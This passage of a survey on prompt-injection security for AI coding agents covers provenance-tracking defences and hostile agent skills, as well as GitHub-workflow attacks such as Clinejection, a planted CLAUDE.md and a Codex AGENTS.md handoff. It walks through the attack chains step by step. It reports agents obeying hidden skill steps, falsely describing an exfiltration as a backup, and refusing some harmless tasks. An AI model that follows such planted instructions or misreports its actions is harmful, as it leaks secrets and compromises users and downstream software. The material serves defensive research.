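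*Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) treats issues, README files, package metadata and saved memories as text that an attacker may have written. By the same standard, an AGENTS.md left by a dependency would be untrusted. Trusted code may still release a single checked value from such text for a single field. For example, if an error log names the file that failed, the code can confirm that the name is a valid path in the project and allow it as the file to edit. The log cannot be used to choose which tool the agent uses or to establish that somebody has approved the change.

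A coding agent has to write patches based on strangers' reports, so a rule that patches may contain only trusted data would make it useless. Santos-Grueiro's system computes the exact change a patch would make to the project, has a validator approve it, and applies only that change. The call needs a separate one-time permission, which keeps a malicious log from triggering a second attempt.

The agent safely completed 231 of 400 live coding tasks, and Santos-Grueiro observed no unauthorised field, effect or call. Of the other 169 tasks, 73 failed because the system could not parse the model's output, 61 because the proposed change was not authorised, and 35 because the authorised change did not complete the task. On AgentDojo, agents safely completed 199 of 720 tasks across six experimental conditions. In one adversarial test, the models still proposed an unauthorised value in 196 of 300 cases,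 but the check outside the model stopped it.

### Who writes the policies

All these designs need someone to decide, for every tool, which arguments matter and which sources may supply them. Santos-Grueiro counted 149 fields across 24 kinds of action, and the first version of the policies for them had 18 faults, half of them serious. Some policies, for example, accepted an approval written in ordinary prose. A specialist did this work on a fixed set of actions, and a developer connecting a new tool server is unlikely to do better.

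Policies that are too strict block ordinary tasks even when there is no attack. Nikolaou and colleagues ran CaMeL and their extension of it, CaMeLoT, on AgentDojo's 97 ordinary tasks, using Claude Haiku 4.5 and no injections. Both systems blocked the same 17 tasks.

CaMeLoT makes a refusal less costly by checking the plan before anything runs. It translates the planner's program into a finite set of states and uses a model checker, a tool that searches every possible path through them, to look for violations. A policy for the shop's email might read:

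AG( *call_send_email* ⇒ *recipient_trusted* )

AG means "in every state on every path", so no branch of the program may send an email to an untrusted recipient. If a branch would, the checker returns the path that breaks the rule, and the planner can try again before the agent has read or sent anything. CaMeLoT could express 22 of CaMeL's 28 AgentDojo policies this way. The other six depend on facts that exist only at run time, such as who has access to a shared file, so CaMeL still has to check those policies while the program runs.

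A model checker can also enforce rules about a whole task, such as requiring an agent to close every incident ticket it opens. CaMeLoT caught all seven deliberately unsafe plans for a security team's agent, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. The researchers chose rules that CaMeL was not built to express, so the comparison shows what CaMeLoT adds but not how often a security team would need it.

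### When the plan depends on what the agent reads

The most serious objection is that some tasks cannot be planned in advance. For example, an agent asked to get a project running has to read the installation notes and then follow them. The planner cannot write the program without seeing the notes, but an agent that has read them is no longer allowed to act.

Costa and colleagues classify about 20 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks as being of this kind, most of them in the banking and Slack environments. In some, the agent must read a file and carry out the instructions in it. FIDES refuses these tasks, and the researchers count that as correct behaviour.

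These designs can handle simpler cases. For example, a user might ask the agent to read three emails and create a calendar event if one of them proposes a meeting. FIDES can ask an isolated model whether any of them does, and allow it to answer only yes or no. The planner sees that one-bit answer, which is too short to contain an instruction, and then has the isolated model fill in the event details. The isolated model can also choose from a short list, provided the designer knows the possible next steps. For installation notes from an unfamiliar project, the designer has no such list.

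Another response is to accept the limit. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, recommends a paper by 11 researchers whose designs "explicitly prevent [agents] from solving arbitrary tasks". This restriction is sensible for an agent that answers customers' questions about their orders, but less so for a coding agent.

Zhang and Lu's ATrust lets an agent act on some of what it reads. At first, it trusts only the user's request. Each time a tool returns text, a small model that Zhang and Lu trained for the purpose splits the text into segments and keeps those the task needs, based on the request and the segments already kept. The kept segments become trusted and guide later steps.

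AgentDyn is a benchmark of 60 longer tasks that often require the agent to follow instructions it finds along the way. Even without an attack, CaMeL completed none of these tasks with any of the five models tested. With GPT-4o on the same benchmark, ATrust cut attack success from 37.8% to 4.4% and raised the share of tasks completed without an attack from 53.3% to 63.3%.

The drawback is that ATrust again relies on a model to enforce the boundary. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent's model, AgentDyn attacks succeeded against ATrust 3.6% of the time. When Zhang and Lu began each injection with a sentence claiming that all the information sources were trusted and useful, the rate rose to 12.1%, still far below the 50.2% for an agent with no defence. ATrust also selects text by relevance, which does not establish who wrote it. If the task is to email the project's maintainer, ATrust would probably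 let in a planted address for the maintainer because it is relevant to the task.

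## Skills as instructions the agent is meant to follow, October 2025 to 2026

Provenance labels work best when an agent takes instructions only from its user and uses other sources only for facts. Skills don't fit this model, because people install them so that the agent will follow someone else's instructions. Anthropic introduced the skill format in October 2025 and released it as an open standard that December. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that several dozen products now support it, including Cursor, GitHub Copilot, Gemini CLI and Codex.

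### How a skill loads

A skill is a folder with one required file, SKILL.md. A short header in this file gives the skill's name and a description of when to use it. The instructions follow in ordinary prose, and the folder may also contain scripts, templates and further documents. To save space in the context, the agent loads all this in stages. Anthropic's *Why use Skills* describes three levels:

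| Level | What loads | When | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Name and description of every installed skill | At the start of each session | Part of the system prompt |
| 2 | The rest of SKILL.md | When the model judges from the description that the skill fits the request | In effect, an extension of the system prompt |
| 3 | Other documents in the folder | When SKILL.md refers to them and the task needs them | The same as SKILL.md, since nothing marks them as less trusted |
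| 3 | Scripts | When the instructions call for them | Programs that run with whatever rights the harness gives them |

In Anthropic's example, a skill for PDF files keeps its advice on forms in a separate document, which the model opens only when it has a form to fill in.

The model usually runs a script without reading its code. Only the script's output enters the context, so the model has to infer what the script did from that output.

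The first level includes the skill's description, so a hostile sentence there reaches the model in every session, even if nobody uses the skill. Li and colleagues point out that a reviewer who studies the instructions but skims the header therefore neglects the part that reaches the model in more sessions.

They also describe a gap between what users approve and what a skill can do. Someone who installs an image converter has agreed to image conversion, but the skill can direct the agent to do anything the agent is able to do. The approval carries over to later sessions and still holds if the skill's contents change, as Cursor's early approvals of tool servers did. A skill's header may list the tools it is supposed to use, but the standard does not say what a harness must do with the list. Claude Code uses it when deciding which tool calls to authorise, while Anthropic's kit for building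 other agents ignores it.

### Why filters for instructions don't help

A common defence against indirect prompt injection is to scan incoming data for text that looks like an instruction. This makes some sense for emails and web pages, which seldom have a good reason to contain instructions for an agent. Eight days after Anthropic introduced skills, Schmotz, Abdelnabi and Andriushchenko (2025) argued in *Agent Skills Enable a New Class of Realistic and Trivially Simple Prompt Injections* that this defence cannot work for skills. A skill consists of instructions, so the filter would flag either all of it or none of it.

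Researchers demonstrated the problem by taking a skill that Anthropic had published for editing presentations and adding a step that looked like a routine backup but sent the finished file to an outside server. When they asked Claude Code to change a slide, it made the change, carried out the extra step and reported that it had made a backup. Earlier in the session, the tester had approved an ordinary editing command and chosen not to be asked again, and that approval also covered the upload. In Claude's web interface, network restrictions blocked the upload, so the researchers had the skill produce a link that would leak a password from the presentation if the user opened it.

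This demonstration was small and reported no success rate. It relied on a user who didn't read the whole skill and didn't want repeated prompts, neither of which is unusual. The argument about filters doesn't depend on the success rate, because even a more capable filter, such as a language model that judges the skill, has to decide whether the user would want a given step. Two skills may differ only in whether they share a file with the user's team or with a stranger.

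Li and colleagues consider the instruction hierarchy inapplicable for a similar reason, since a hostile SKILL.md is already in the layer that the hierarchy treats as trusted.

### Comparing what a skill does with what it declares

A skill does, however, state its purpose, so a checker can compare the description with the behaviour. An image converter that reads passwords is suspicious even if no one can define a hostile instruction. This is the best reply to Schmotz and colleagues, and Wu, Li and Liu tested it on a large scale in *Behavioral Integrity Verification for AI Agent Skills* (May 2026).

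Their method, BIV, describes every skill *s* with a fixed vocabulary of 29 capabilities, such as reading files or sending data over a network. *D*(*s*) is the set of capabilities the skill declares, and *A*(*s*) is the set that its code and instructions use. BIV then computes two differences:

*U*(*s*) = *A*(*s*) \ *D*(*s*), the capabilities it uses without declaring them

*O*(*s*) = *D*(*s*) \ *A*(*s*), the capabilities it declares but never uses

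Suppose the altered presentation skill declares that it reads and writes files. Its hidden step also sends data over a network, so *U*(*s*) contains network sending and a reviewer knows where to look. Ordinary programs extract capabilities from code and structured fields, while a language model extracts them from prose and must quote the passages it relies on.

Wu, Li and Liu applied BIV to 49,943 skills from the registry for OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent. It found at least one mismatch in 80.0% of them, so a mismatch alone is weak evidence of malice. A classifier combining fixed rules with a language model then attributed 81.1% of the mismatches it labelled to oversight, such as careless documentation, and 18.9% to hostile intent. The hostile share varied widely by kind of capability, at 96% for mismatches involving manipulative instructions and 10% for those involving file access.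 People checked a sample of the capability findings but not these judgements of intent, so the 81.1% is only an estimate.

To detect malicious skills, a language model then judges each skill with the BIV findings in front of it, and a fixed rule overrides a verdict of "safe" when those findings indicate high risk. The researchers tested this on 906 skills, 404 of them malicious. F1 combines the share of malicious skills caught and the share of alarms that were correct, with 1 as a perfect score:

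| Malicious skills | Number | Caught | Alarms that were correct | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 404 | 93% | 97% | 0.95 |
| Synthetic, first method | 160 | 97% | 99% | 0.98 |
| Synthetic, second method | 200 | 96% | 100% | 0.98 |
| From real attacks | 44 | 64% | 74% | 0.68 |

The headline score comes mostly from attacks that the researchers generated themselves using other teams' published methods. BIV missed about a third of the 44 real attacks. The same language model did worse without the BIV findings, with an F1 of 0.47 on the real attacks and 0.81 overall, so BIV's comparison clearly helps.

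BIV is a partial reply to Schmotz and colleagues. It can recognise many hostile skills without separating instructions from data, but it needs the skill's description to be specific. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that it records whether a skill sends data, but not where. A skill that openly offers online backups would therefore show no mismatch if it sent the backups to an attacker. BIV also examines skills without running them, so it can miss behaviour that appears only at run time.

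### From a skill's text to a sensitive operation

If a hostile skill gets past review, the harness may still stop it. In September 2026, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Trust Their Skills?*, presented TrustProbe, a program that looks for places where a harness fails to. They tested 11 open-source agents, including OpenClaw, OpenCode and Qwen Code:

1. TrustProbe analyses an agent's source code for call paths that lead to sensitive operations, such as running a command or writing a file. It found 1,566 in the 11 agents.
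2. For each path, a language model writes a plausible skill, and TrustProbe puts a unique marker in a part that an attacker would control.
3. The agent uses the skill in a fresh session. If the marker does not reach the sensitive operation, TrustProbe revises the skill and tries again, within a fixed budget.
4. A path counts as a vulnerability only if the marker arrives and the researchers can also confirm a harmful effect, such as a change to a test file.

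They verified 104 vulnerabilities, at least one in every agent. Of these, 49 let a skill's author choose a command, 27 disclosed files, 22 changed files, five sent network requests and one ran code inside the agent.

The main tests used permissive settings, so the researchers repeated them with the strictest approval settings that allow an agent to run unattended. Eight of the agents had such settings. These agents accounted for 89 of the vulnerabilities, 31 of which could still be exploited. In some cases the code carried out the operation without checking the approval policy, and in others it checked the policy, but the policy did not cover that operation. Both faults are in the harness, so its developers can fix them without making the model harder to persuade. Few of the agents took into account that a request came from a skill, and those that did used this to grant permission. OpenClaw,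 for example, has a setting that automatically trusts programs bundled with an installed skill.

TrustProbe also gives some evidence that agents are more likely to follow text in a skill than the same text in a message. Wang and colleagues removed the header from each successful skill and sent the rest to the agent as a user's prompt. Only 33 of the 104 attacks worked this way, including one of 24 in OpenClaw and nine of 13 in Pochi, a coding agent. When an attack failed, the agent rarely refused and instead did something else. OpenClaw's system prompt tells the model to find a matching skill and follow it, but gives no such instruction for a pasted message. The comparison probably overstates the difference, because the researchers tested only attacks that had already worked as skills. Agents vary from run to run, so some of these attacks might also have failed as skills on a second attempt.

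All of these tests used one model, deepseek-v4-flash, and a stronger one might decline more often. The count covers missing checks, and not everyone would call each one a vulnerability, since some skills exist to run commands. The researchers also ran 633 real skills in these agents, and in 25.1% of 2,963 runs the skill's text travelled along one of the vulnerable paths. Nearly all of that may have been legitimate use, so a developer cannot just close the paths, but has to add a check that lets ordinary skills through.

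### How often agents go along with a hostile skill

TrustProbe searches until it finds an attack that works, so it doesn't measure how often an agent would fall for a typical malicious skill. *AgentTrap* (Zhuang, Xing and colleagues, May 2026) comes closer to measuring this. It has 91 tasks with a malicious skill and 50 with a harmless one. The user always asks for something ordinary, such as a report or a spreadsheet. Ten of the malicious skills came from a public marketplace, and the researchers made the other 81 by altering popular harmless ones.

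They gave most models the tasks twice, once with a minimal set of tools and once inside a full harness. A separate layer carried out all actions in a sandbox and recorded them. The judges looked first for physical evidence, such as a changed file, and a language model assessed the less clear cases. These are some of the results for the 91 malicious tasks:

| Model | Harness | Attack succeeded | Agent blocked it | Other or unclear |
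|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Minimal | 17 | 30 | 44 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Code | 33 | 56 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku | Minimal | 27 | 1 | 63 |
| Claude Haiku | Claude Code | 72 | 3 | 16 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Minimal | 43 | 0 | 48 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Codex CLI | 64 | 2 | 25 |
| Kimi K2.6 | Minimal | 75 | 5 | 11 |

Sonnet both blocked more attacks and fell for more of them in Claude Code than under the minimal harness, because under the minimal harness it often never reached the hostile part of the skill. As in AgentDojo, a low number of successful attacks does not always mean the agent was careful. Sonnet also refused five of the 50 harmless tasks under the minimal harness and none in Claude Code.

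Agents were best at spotting hidden text and obvious attempts to override their instructions, and much worse at spotting harmful steps that resembled setup work, such as changing a configuration or connecting a service. Zhuang and colleagues found that models often completed the user's task and treated the harmful side effect as a normal part of it. A user who checked only the finished report would have seen no sign of the harm. The researchers balanced the tasks across 16 kinds of harm, so the figures don't predict how often a marketplace skill would cause harm.

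*Towards a Risk Assessment of Malicious Skill Files in Coding Agents* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, August 2026) reports higher rates but measures something weaker. The researchers worked with Transurban, a toll-road company that was considering such agents. They took 471 commands from a public library of security tests and had each of six language models write an innocent description for every command, which produced 2,826 hostile skill files. They then gave Gemini CLI and Qwen Code the same request to build a small web app in a folder containing one of these files. The agents approved all their own actions and had two minutes.

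Across 5,629 completed runs, the attack succeeded in 95.5 to 96.1% of those with Gemini CLI and 71.6 to 74.0% of those with Qwen Code, depending on how the researchers corrected the judges' errors. The choice of model to write the description made little difference. The agents explicitly recognised a threat in only 1.99% of runs. When an attack failed, the agent had usually overlooked the hostile step or continued without it.

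"Success" here includes cases where the agent only said it would carry out the step. The researchers could confirm that a command had run in only one case, and they attribute the low number to the time limit and the sandbox. Yang and colleagues argue that the decision to comply is already the breach, which is fair as far as the model is concerned. But some of these agents might have reread the command and stopped, and in normal use a permission prompt might have stopped others. The request also told the agents to review the available skills and carry out the necessary steps, which made compliance more likely.

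The figure for Qwen Code is less certain, because the three language models that judged each run agreed no more on Qwen than chance would predict. The rate would have been 22.4% using one model's verdicts alone and 94.8% using another's. A person labelled a sample without seeing the models' votes, and the resulting estimate of 70.9% supports the majority verdict.

### Skills that do harm only in combination

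Reviewers usually check skills one at a time, but the agent reads them all into one context, where the output of one skill becomes input for the next. In *Stealth Apart, Harm Together*, Zhu, Lyu and colleagues (2026) studied attacks that divide a harmful goal among several skills. In one example, three skills help review a patient's prescriptions. Each handles a certain kind of warning in a slightly different way, for a reason a clinician might accept, but together they keep a serious warning from reaching the doctor.

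The researchers built 213 such cases from real marketplace skills, averaging 3.25 skills per case, and ran them on three agents with eight models. The attacks succeeded 89.4% of the time on average, ranging from 76.5% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 97.1% for Qwen 3 72B. These rates are high partly because the researchers kept only cases that had already worked once. In a more informative test on cases with three skills, restoring any one skill to its original version reduced the success rate to between 13 and 18%, which shows that the harm depended on the combination.

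Scanners that read one skill at a time passed 87 to 94% of the altered skills, nearly as many as they passed of the originals. This was expected, since each change was defensible by itself. Scanners given all the skills in a case together still passed 82 to 83% of the altered sets. Zhu and colleagues did better with a scanner that lists what each skill commits the agent to do, works out what follows from all of them together, and generates a situation in which that would be harmful. It caught over 30 percentage points more of the attacks in which each skill builds on the last, but improved less on other kinds.

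The attacker needs to get several skills onto the same agent, which is difficult if users choose skills one at a time but fairly easy if they install a publisher's whole bundle with one approval. Nobody has reported how often attackers do this outside a sandbox.

Skills can also be risky in combination without anyone planning it. If one skill reads private files and another sends data out, an agent with both has two of the three capabilities in Willison's lethal trifecta. *When Safe Skills Collide* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) estimates how common such pairs are. Of 1,520 skills from the marketplace ClawHub, 651 passed a check for ten dangerous combinations of capabilities. Those 651 skills form 211,575 pairs, and 22.25% of the pairs failed the same check. People audited a sample of 200 findings with help from two language models and judged about 18% to be real risks, which lowers the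 estimate to roughly 4% of all pairs.

A real risk of this kind causes harm only if the agent uses the capabilities together. In a small test with explicit harmful requests, Claude Haiku 4.5 began the harmful sequence in all 39 trials, Opus 4.7 stopped after the first step and Sonnet 4.6 refused. Compliance was highest when the researchers installed no skills. A coding agent can already read files and use the network, so in this test the extra skills added nothing the model needed. The deliberate attacks differ because the altered skills change what the model treats as good practice.

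Checking skills one at a time is still useful against crude attacks, but it can't show whether the whole set is safe together. Reviewers also need to check each new skill against those already installed. The number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of skills, and even a complete check of pairs can miss attacks that need three or more skills.

### What remains after a user removes a skill

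The taxonomy by Li and colleagues, first published in April 2026 and revised since, explains why deleting a hostile skill's folder may not undo its effects. While the skill was active, it could direct the agent to change AGENTS.md, saved notes or settings files, and these changes stay in effect in later sessions. Nothing in the files shows which lines the user wrote and which came from the skill. If the skill has already sent out an access key, the key is still compromised after the skill is deleted.

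A skill is a folder of ordinary files that each user copies, and the agent doesn't check with the publisher before using it. So when a marketplace withdraws a skill, the copies on users' machines and in other people's collections keep working, and the standard provides no way to revoke them.

Sealing the agent's main configuration files, as in Zha and Wang's defence, would keep a skill from making lasting changes to them. Li and colleagues expect few complaints if the user can still approve an edit, since hardly any legitimate skill needs to change these files without the user knowing. Tying approval to a hash of the skill's contents has the same limit as pinning a tool server's entry. The hash would not cover a web page that the skill tells the agent to consult, and the page's owner can change the page at any time.

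Cleaning up afterwards is harder, because the agent usually makes the changes with its own editing tool. A log would show that the agent edited AGENTS.md, but to link the edit to a skill, the harness would also have to record which skills were in context at the time.

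## Agents that read strangers' issues and code, 2026

In most of the cases so far, a developer had started the agent and could have watched it work. By 2026, many agents started automatically. Software projects on GitHub use build pipelines, jobs that run automatically when someone opens an issue or a pull request (a proposed change), or at a set time. A workflow file in the project defines each job and the credentials it gets. Some teams have added agents to these jobs to sort new issues or review pull requests. *When an AI agent came knocking*, an account by Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper from the monitoring company Datadog, reports more than 10,000 public workflows that use Anthropic's ready-made action for running Claude Code.

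A GitHub workflow job that runs an agent on a stranger's issue can involve all five domains. The text of the issue becomes part of the agent's context, and anyone with a GitHub account can write an issue. The workflow file and the project's AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md are configuration. The agent may find skills in the project folder, and it has tools for running commands or editing issues. The job also downloads packages, shares stored files with other jobs and may hold the credentials that publish the finished software. This makes it part of the supply chain of everyone who installs that software. Nobody is there to answer a permission prompt, so the workflow's author has to approve the agent's tools in advance.

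The security company Aikido described the risky pattern as a workflow that pastes text from an issue into the prompt of an agent with privileges. It listed Gemini CLI, Claude Code and Codex among the agents that people use this way.

### From an issue title to a published package

Cline is an open-source coding agent whose makers have celebrated 5 million installations. On 21 December 2025, they added a workflow that started Claude Code whenever someone opened an issue, so that the agent could write a first reply. The security researcher Adnan Khan found later that month that a single issue could lead to a hostile release of Cline. Khan's *Clinejection* sets out the stages:

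| Stage | Domain it reached | Missing check |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger opens an issue, and the workflow copies its title into the agent's prompt | Context | The workflow let any GitHub user start the agent |
| The title leads the agent to install a package | Tools | The agent could run any command without approval |
| The package's installer runs the stranger's code | Supply chain | Nobody had reviewed the package |
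| That code replaces files in a cache that the project's jobs share | Supply chain | A job that read strangers' text could write where a release job would later read |
| The nightly release job loads the cached files and runs the code in them | Supply chain | The job did not verify the contents of the files |
| The code steals the tokens for publishing Cline | Supply chain | Tokens for test releases could also publish the real ones |
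| The thief publishes a release, and developers install it | Supply chain of every user | A valid token was enough to publish |

The attacker did not have to change Cline's configuration, because it was already permissive. But the developers had limited the job's GitHub token, and the only other secret in the job was an API key for Anthropic's models, so the agent seemed to have no way to publish anything. The shared cache provided a way, because GitHub lets any job on a project's main branch write to it. The release job looked up its cached packages under a key that included a hash, but the hash covered only the project's list of required packages, so it did not reveal whether someone had changed the stored files.

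Khan tested the first stages on a copy of the project, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the model. The issue title presented the installation as something the agent's tools needed, and the agent complied in every attempt. The agent could not inspect the installer's code before it ran, because the same command downloaded and ran it.

Khan reported the problem to Cline on 1 January 2026 and tried three more times to get a response. Khan published the findings on 9 February, and Cline removed the workflow the same day. It also stopped using the cache in its release jobs and replaced its credentials. The next day, someone emailed Khan anonymously, claiming to have working tokens for publishing Cline. Khan passed this on, and Cline replied that it had revoked all the old tokens and that users didn't need to do anything.

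Cline had deleted the wrong token for npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages. On 17 February, someone used the exposed token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program. The only change was an installation script that also installed OpenClaw, a personal agent that users had not asked for. Cline published a clean version eight hours later and then revoked the right token. OpenClaw is not malware, so the damage was probably small, but the thief could just as easily have added something worse.

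Khan was not certain that the thief had got in through the issue workflow. Several release jobs had failed between 31 January and 3 February in a way that suggested cache tampering, perhaps with a tool Khan had published earlier. A later investigation, *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, concluded that the thief had found Khan's test before Khan announced the flaw and used the same prompt injection.

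Only the first two missing checks in the table involve a language model. Khan notes that the other techniques were well known and that the agent gave outsiders an easier way to use them. Limiting the agent to reading files and posting replies would have stopped this attack at the second stage. Keeping the cache out of release jobs would have protected the publishing tokens from this attack even if the agent had followed every instruction in the issue title.

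### Flaws in the vendors' own tools

The problem behind Clinejection extends beyond one company's careless settings. At the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, Elad Meged of the security company Novee presented attacks on workflows and tools from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. According to Arent's notes on the talk, Meged chose these vendors so that nobody could say the developers didn't understand how agents work.

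Anthropic's action for Claude Code has a mode in which Anthropic chooses the default permissions. Meged first attacked those defaults and then two assumptions in Claude Code itself:

| What Claude Code allowed without asking | Why this was unsafe | What Anthropic changed |
|---|---|---|
| Some version-control commands, after 23 checks for suspicious text | An ordinary option of one command could start another program | It removed most shell commands from the defaults |
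| More than 40 commands that only read files | The rule that kept such commands inside the project folder did not cover all of them, so the agent could read secrets elsewhere | It closed the channel that had published the results |
| Web requests to about 98 well-known sites | One site publicly counts requests for its users' files, so a pattern of requests could reveal a secret | It fixed the flaw in version 2.1.163 |

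Anthropic made these repairs over about three months. When it received the second report, it first replied that the rule had never been meant as a security barrier, one of several disputes over what counts as a flaw in an agent. In each of the repaired cases, one part of the harness classed an action as safe, and another part relied on that decision where it did not hold. Meged recommends auditing agents for such handovers.

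The official record of the third flaw, MITRE's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026), listed no known exploitation as of 23 June. According to Anthropic's advisory, reprinted by GitLab, users with automatic updates had already received the fix. Khan, however, had advised Cline's users to turn automatic updates off. Both approaches were good ones, because an update may repair a flaw or deliver an attacker's code, and a user can't easily tell in advance which it will do.

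Other researchers reached similar results. In June, Microsoft (2026) reported that Anthropic's action could expose a job's secrets when the agent processed untrusted GitHub content. GMO Flatt Security found that one mode of the action did not check whether a human user had triggered it. It used the workflow that sorts Claude Code's own issues as an example of what an attacker could exploit.

Google sorted new issues in Gemini CLI's own project with its action for Gemini CLI, which approved every tool call automatically. The harness removed credentials from the process in which the agent ran commands, but the agent could still read them from the parent process. A list of permitted commands should have prevented this, but the harness did not enforce it when running commands. A stranger could therefore have gained the ability to change the project's code by opening one issue.

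Novee had also found that a stranger could get Gemini CLI to load hostile configuration and run commands before the sandbox started, according to a news report reposted by longform.social. The flaw affected only unattended runs. An advisory from the UAE Cyber Security Council (2026) lists it as CVE-2026-12537, with the maximum severity rating of 10.0. Arent reports that Google redesigned how Gemini CLI decides what to trust, rather than only patching the flaw.

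Severity ratings describe what an attacker could do. An August bulletin from the Thai Red Cross (2026) on the Claude Code and Gemini CLI flaws found no evidence that anyone had used these attacks against real targets.

### An instruction file left for the next run

The Codex case involved a workflow that OpenAI used to find duplicate issues. On paper, the design was careful:

1. A first Codex run read the new issue and classified it. Since a stranger had written the issue, OpenAI gave this run strict instructions and did not trust it with the job's GitHub token.
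2. An ordinary program checked the classification.
3. A second Codex run, which had the token, applied the label.

Both runs worked in the same folder. A hostile issue could lead the first run to leave an AGENTS.md file there while still returning a valid classification. The program between the two runs checked only the classification, so it would miss the file. The second run, which could make changes on GitHub, would then load AGENTS.md as its own instructions.

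Codex is supposed to load AGENTS.md, and the check between the two runs worked as designed. OpenAI had protected the output it expected from the first run, but a second output reached the next run through the shared folder. As in the example of the maintainer's address, Codex trusted the file because of its name and location, although the text in it came from a stranger.

In NVIDIA's experiment, a malicious dependency wrote the AGENTS.md file, but here the agent wrote it, so pinning every dependency would not have helped. OpenAI had planned no changes after NVIDIA's 2025 report. This time it split the workflow into two jobs with separate copies of the project and made the sandbox read-only. It also added AGENTS.md to the files that Codex protects from changes, which should help in other workflows too.

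An agent can also damage a project's existing instruction file. *IssueTrojanBench* (Vaughan, 2026) discusses a benchmark of hostile issues with an attack success rate of 79%. Some of the issues direct the agent to weaken the rules in AGENTS.md, and later sessions start with the weaker rules. Vaughan recommends that maintainers review changes to this file as they would review code, and that automated agents not be allowed to write to it. Teams that let an agent keep project notes in AGENTS.md would have to move those notes elsewhere.

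### Reviewing code that may be hostile

Securing instruction files does not protect an agent from hostile text in the code it has to read. In July 2026, the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, published an attack called Friendly Fire. In the attack, a developer asks an agent to check a third-party library for security problems, and text spread across the library's source code leads the agent to run the attacker's code.

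AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief* reports that the attack worked on Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8, and on Codex with GPT-5.5. Both products ran in automatic modes with otherwise default settings. The library carried the attack without any hooks, skills, plugins, tool servers or configuration files.

A filter for instructions would struggle here, much as it would with skills, because source code is full of comments about how to build and test it. A reviewer may also have good reason to run the code, for instance to confirm a suspected bug. But developers request such a review because they do not yet trust the library, so it makes little sense to do it on a computer that holds their passwords, with an agent that can decide to run the library's code. Reading the code in one session without a shell, and running it in another on a disposable machine, would be slower but much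 safer.

### Attacks that Claude Code refused

The best contrary evidence comes from a real campaign. Between 27 February and 2 March 2026, a GitHub account called hackerbot-claw opened 16 pull requests and two issues across nine repositories, according to the activity log that Hamsen and colleagues examined. The account described itself as an autonomous security research agent running on Claude Opus 4.5. Pillar Security thinks a human chose the strategy and left the individual steps to the agent. In *Active Exploitation of Weak GitHub Actions Configurations*, an advisory for the Open Source Security Foundation, Robinson (2026) warned maintainers on 1 March that the account was stealing credentials.

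One target used Claude Code to review pull requests. In *hackerbot-claw*, an analysis for the security company StepSecurity, Sharma (2026) describes how the attacker submitted a pull request that replaced the project's CLAUDE.md with a version instructing the agent to change another file and post a false approval. The workflow loaded the attacker's version and told the agent to treat it as the project's main instructions. Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6, refused and warned the maintainers not to merge the change. The attacker then disguised the instructions as ordinary review guidelines, and Claude Code refused again.

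Pillar calls this the only control in the campaign that stopped an attack as it happened, but something similar happened at Datadog a day earlier. Datadog uses Claude to assign new issues to teams, and hackerbot-claw opened two issues containing instructions for that agent. Claude identified both as manipulation attempts and sorted them normally.

The campaign's successful attacks used older methods. At Datadog, the attacker put a command in a file's name, and an ordinary script in another workflow ran it. The attacker could then add a branch to the project, but Datadog's rules stopped them from changing the main one. At Aqua Security, which makes the vulnerability scanner Trivy, a workflow ran code from the attacker's pull request and exposed a powerful access token. The attacker used the token to take over the repository, delete years of releases and publish a suspicious version of Trivy's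 editor extension.

Claude refused in all four attempts against it, while conventional scripts failed at several well-run projects. Four attempts are few, and most were crude. The issues at Datadog openly told the agent to ignore its previous instructions, and Datadog had warned the agent about such text in its prompt. Khan's issue title looked like routine setup advice, and Opus 4.5 followed it every time. Zhuang and colleagues found the same difference with hostile skills. Friendly Fire also worked on Sonnet 4.6, the model that had refused the planted CLAUDE.md. A model's refusal of one attack is therefore weak evidence that it will refuse another.

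At the project with the planted CLAUDE.md, the harness would have limited the damage if the model had complied. The agent had no permission to edit files or commit changes, but it could post comments, so it might still have posted the false approval. A maintainer who relied on that comment could have merged the malicious file, and everyone who later used Claude Code on the project would have loaded it.

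### A pipeline that expects the model to fail

Hamsen and colleagues recommend a design that limits what a persuaded agent can do. In their example, an agent sorts pull requests into three categories by title:

1. A script saves the title to a file, without inserting it into the agent's prompt.
2. The agent may read only that file and edit only one other, in which it writes the category.
3. A program accepts the answer only if it is exactly one of the three permitted words.
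4. A separate step, which does not involve the model, receives the GitHub token and applies the label.

Saving the title to a file gives only modest protection, because the text still enters the model's context, although with the lower rank of tool output. The other steps give more protection. A hostile title can still get its pull request into the wrong category, but the three permitted words can't carry an instruction to the next step. The yes-or-no answers in FIDES work the same way.

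OpenAI's workflow also checked the first run's answer before using it. But Datadog's agent can edit only one file, so it cannot leave an AGENTS.md behind, and no second agent would read one if it did. This design works well for assigning labels. An agent that repairs code, however, has to edit many files and often has to run them, so its team would still need to keep shared caches and publishing credentials out of the job.

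### Packages that use the developer's own agent

In Clinejection, an agent gave an attacker access to the supply chain. Attackers have also used the supply chain to reach agents on developers' computers. In an early case in August 2025, malicious releases of Nx, a popular build tool for JavaScript projects, used coding agents already installed on developers' machines to search for files worth stealing.

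The malicious code was already running with the developer's rights, so the agent gave it no new access. But an agent can search an unfamiliar computer from a short description, so the attacker doesn't need to write a program that anticipates where each developer keeps secrets. Pinning packages to reviewed versions helps more here than making the model more suspicious, because a malicious package that never runs cannot start the agent.

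A worm called ChainDrop used the agent's configuration instead. According to the Thai Red Cross bulletin, Pillar Security reported on 4 August 2026 that the worm's operators had spread it through npm and planted two settings in compromised repositories: a hook that runs when a Claude Code session starts, and a task that runs when someone opens the folder in VS Code. The hostile code could therefore run without the developer installing a package.

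Workspace trust is supposed to guard against such settings, but it works best with unfamiliar projects. The developers most likely to open a compromised repository already work on it and probably approved the folder long ago. Unless the product requests approval again when a hook or task changes, the worm's settings can take effect after a routine pull of colleagues' changes.

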